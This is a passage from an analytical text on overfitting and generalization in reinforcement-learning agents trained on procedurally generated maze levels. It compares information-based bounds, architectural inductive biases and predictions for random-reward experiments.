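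Reducing the information does not guarantee better play either. When Garcin and colleagues prioritized training levels that were hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank, but the average test score was 3% lower than with random selection. Prioritizing levels where the critic made large errors lowered the accuracy only to 35%, but raised the average test score by 30%.

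In their later study of separate actor and critic networks, Garcin and colleagues show that even an ideal actor may have to reveal something about the level. They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. If one level has more defective parts than another, the agent's correct decisions to reject parts are a clue to which level it is in.

### Why the limit is not a guarantee

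The formula comes from Bertran and colleagues, but their version measures how much the learned policy reveals about the entire training set, averaged over the training sets the generator could have produced. This quantity can be far larger than the information about which of the known levels the agent is currently in.

A simplified random-reward test shows why the difference matters. Suppose each level shows a unique picture and the agent has to go left or right. One coin toss per level decides which direction earns +1 and which earns −1. An agent that has memorized 1,000 levels averages 1 on them and 0 on new ones, so its gap is 1. Here D is 2, and the information about the current level is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. The formula would then wrongly limit the gap to √(2 × 4 / 1,000 × 6.9), or about 0.24, when the actual gap is 1.

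The formula holds with the original quantity. The policy reveals the results of 1,000 coin tosses, or 693 nats of information, which makes the limit about 2.4. This limit is uninformative because the gap in this game can never exceed 2. The information about the current level is therefore best treated as a statistical indicator of overfitting, supported by the Procgen correlation, rather than as a proven limit on it.

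### Are ten mazes simply too few?

The agents trained on ten mazes may have failed on new ones because they lacked information, not because the learner was defective. Many rules earn a reward of 2.1 on ten mazes, including "collect the diamonds" and "follow these ten routes", and nothing in the training rewards shows which of them will work elsewhere. The results partly support this explanation. Test reward rose with the number of training levels, and all three groups of networks scored below zero on new mazes after training on ten.

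Test reward depends on the network's architecture as well as the training levels. When trained on 1,000 ordinary BASIC levels, ConvNets and MLPs both earned 2.1 in training, but on new mazes ConvNets earned 2.0 and MLPs earned 1.6. Song and colleagues found that architecture also affected generalization in CoinRun. Every network could have learned any of the rules that fit the training data, but different architectures tended to find different ones.

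The number of mazes a learner needs therefore depends on the assumptions built into it. A program designed to plan routes and to treat each kind of object as having a fixed value could learn all five values in a single BASIC maze by collecting every object once, with the key last. Ten mazes contain more than enough information for this program, but apparently not for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

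None of the ordinary neural networks tested succeeded with ten mazes, so the comparison of architectures does not show that any such network could have. It also does not show that failing with ten mazes is irrational, because a learner that assumed fixed object values would do badly in a game where an object's value depended on its location. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that generalization depends on how well the learner's inductive bias fits the task, but they had no formal measure of that fit.

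### What the accounts predict for random rewards

At a flip probability of 0.5, the training levels carry no information about the reward signs in a new level. The accounts predict different outcomes in this case.

Bertran and colleagues' argument implies that the training objective should strongly favour memorization, because an agent that does not know the signs can earn only about 0.06 per level. Agents should therefore memorize as many signs as their networks and training time allow, and the training rewards fit this prediction.

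The epistemic account predicts that agents will be overconfident in new levels. An agent doesn't know the signs of the other four objects there, so its best policy is to take only the key, even though almost every level contains another object worth collecting. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty can consist entirely of actions that would be wrong if the agent knew which environment it was in. But training rewards agents like Agent-3 for collecting objects whose signs they have memorized, and never for leaving objects alone in an unfamiliar maze.

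The 2018 test could not reveal this overconfidence because the test levels kept their original rewards, so collecting objects indiscriminately did not lower the average reward. A better test would also draw new random signs for the test levels. An agent that took each of the four objects with probability one half and then the key would average about −1.6 there, compared with 0.06 for the cautious policy. Most of the loss would come from rare levels where only the key is valuable, because rescaling gives every other object a reward of −21.

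If the account based on level identity is right, the policy should reveal a great deal about the level, since an agent has to recognize a maze to recall its signs. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. Measuring it in the action probabilities would be more informative than measuring it inside the network, because an agent in an ordinary maze also has to represent the layout. The account also implies that the gap between training and test reward will shrink when the agent can no longer memorize every level. The gap did shrink, from 2.1 with 1,000 levels to 1.3 with 10,000, but only because the training reward fell; the test reward was −0.1 in both cases.

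The underdetermination objection is entirely correct for the random signs, because an agent cannot predict the signs in a new level, whatever its inductive bias and however many levels it trained on. Architecture should therefore matter much less on new mazes than it does with ordinary rewards. After training on 1,000 random-reward levels, the three groups of networks differed by at most 0.2 on new mazes, half as much as with ordinary rewards.
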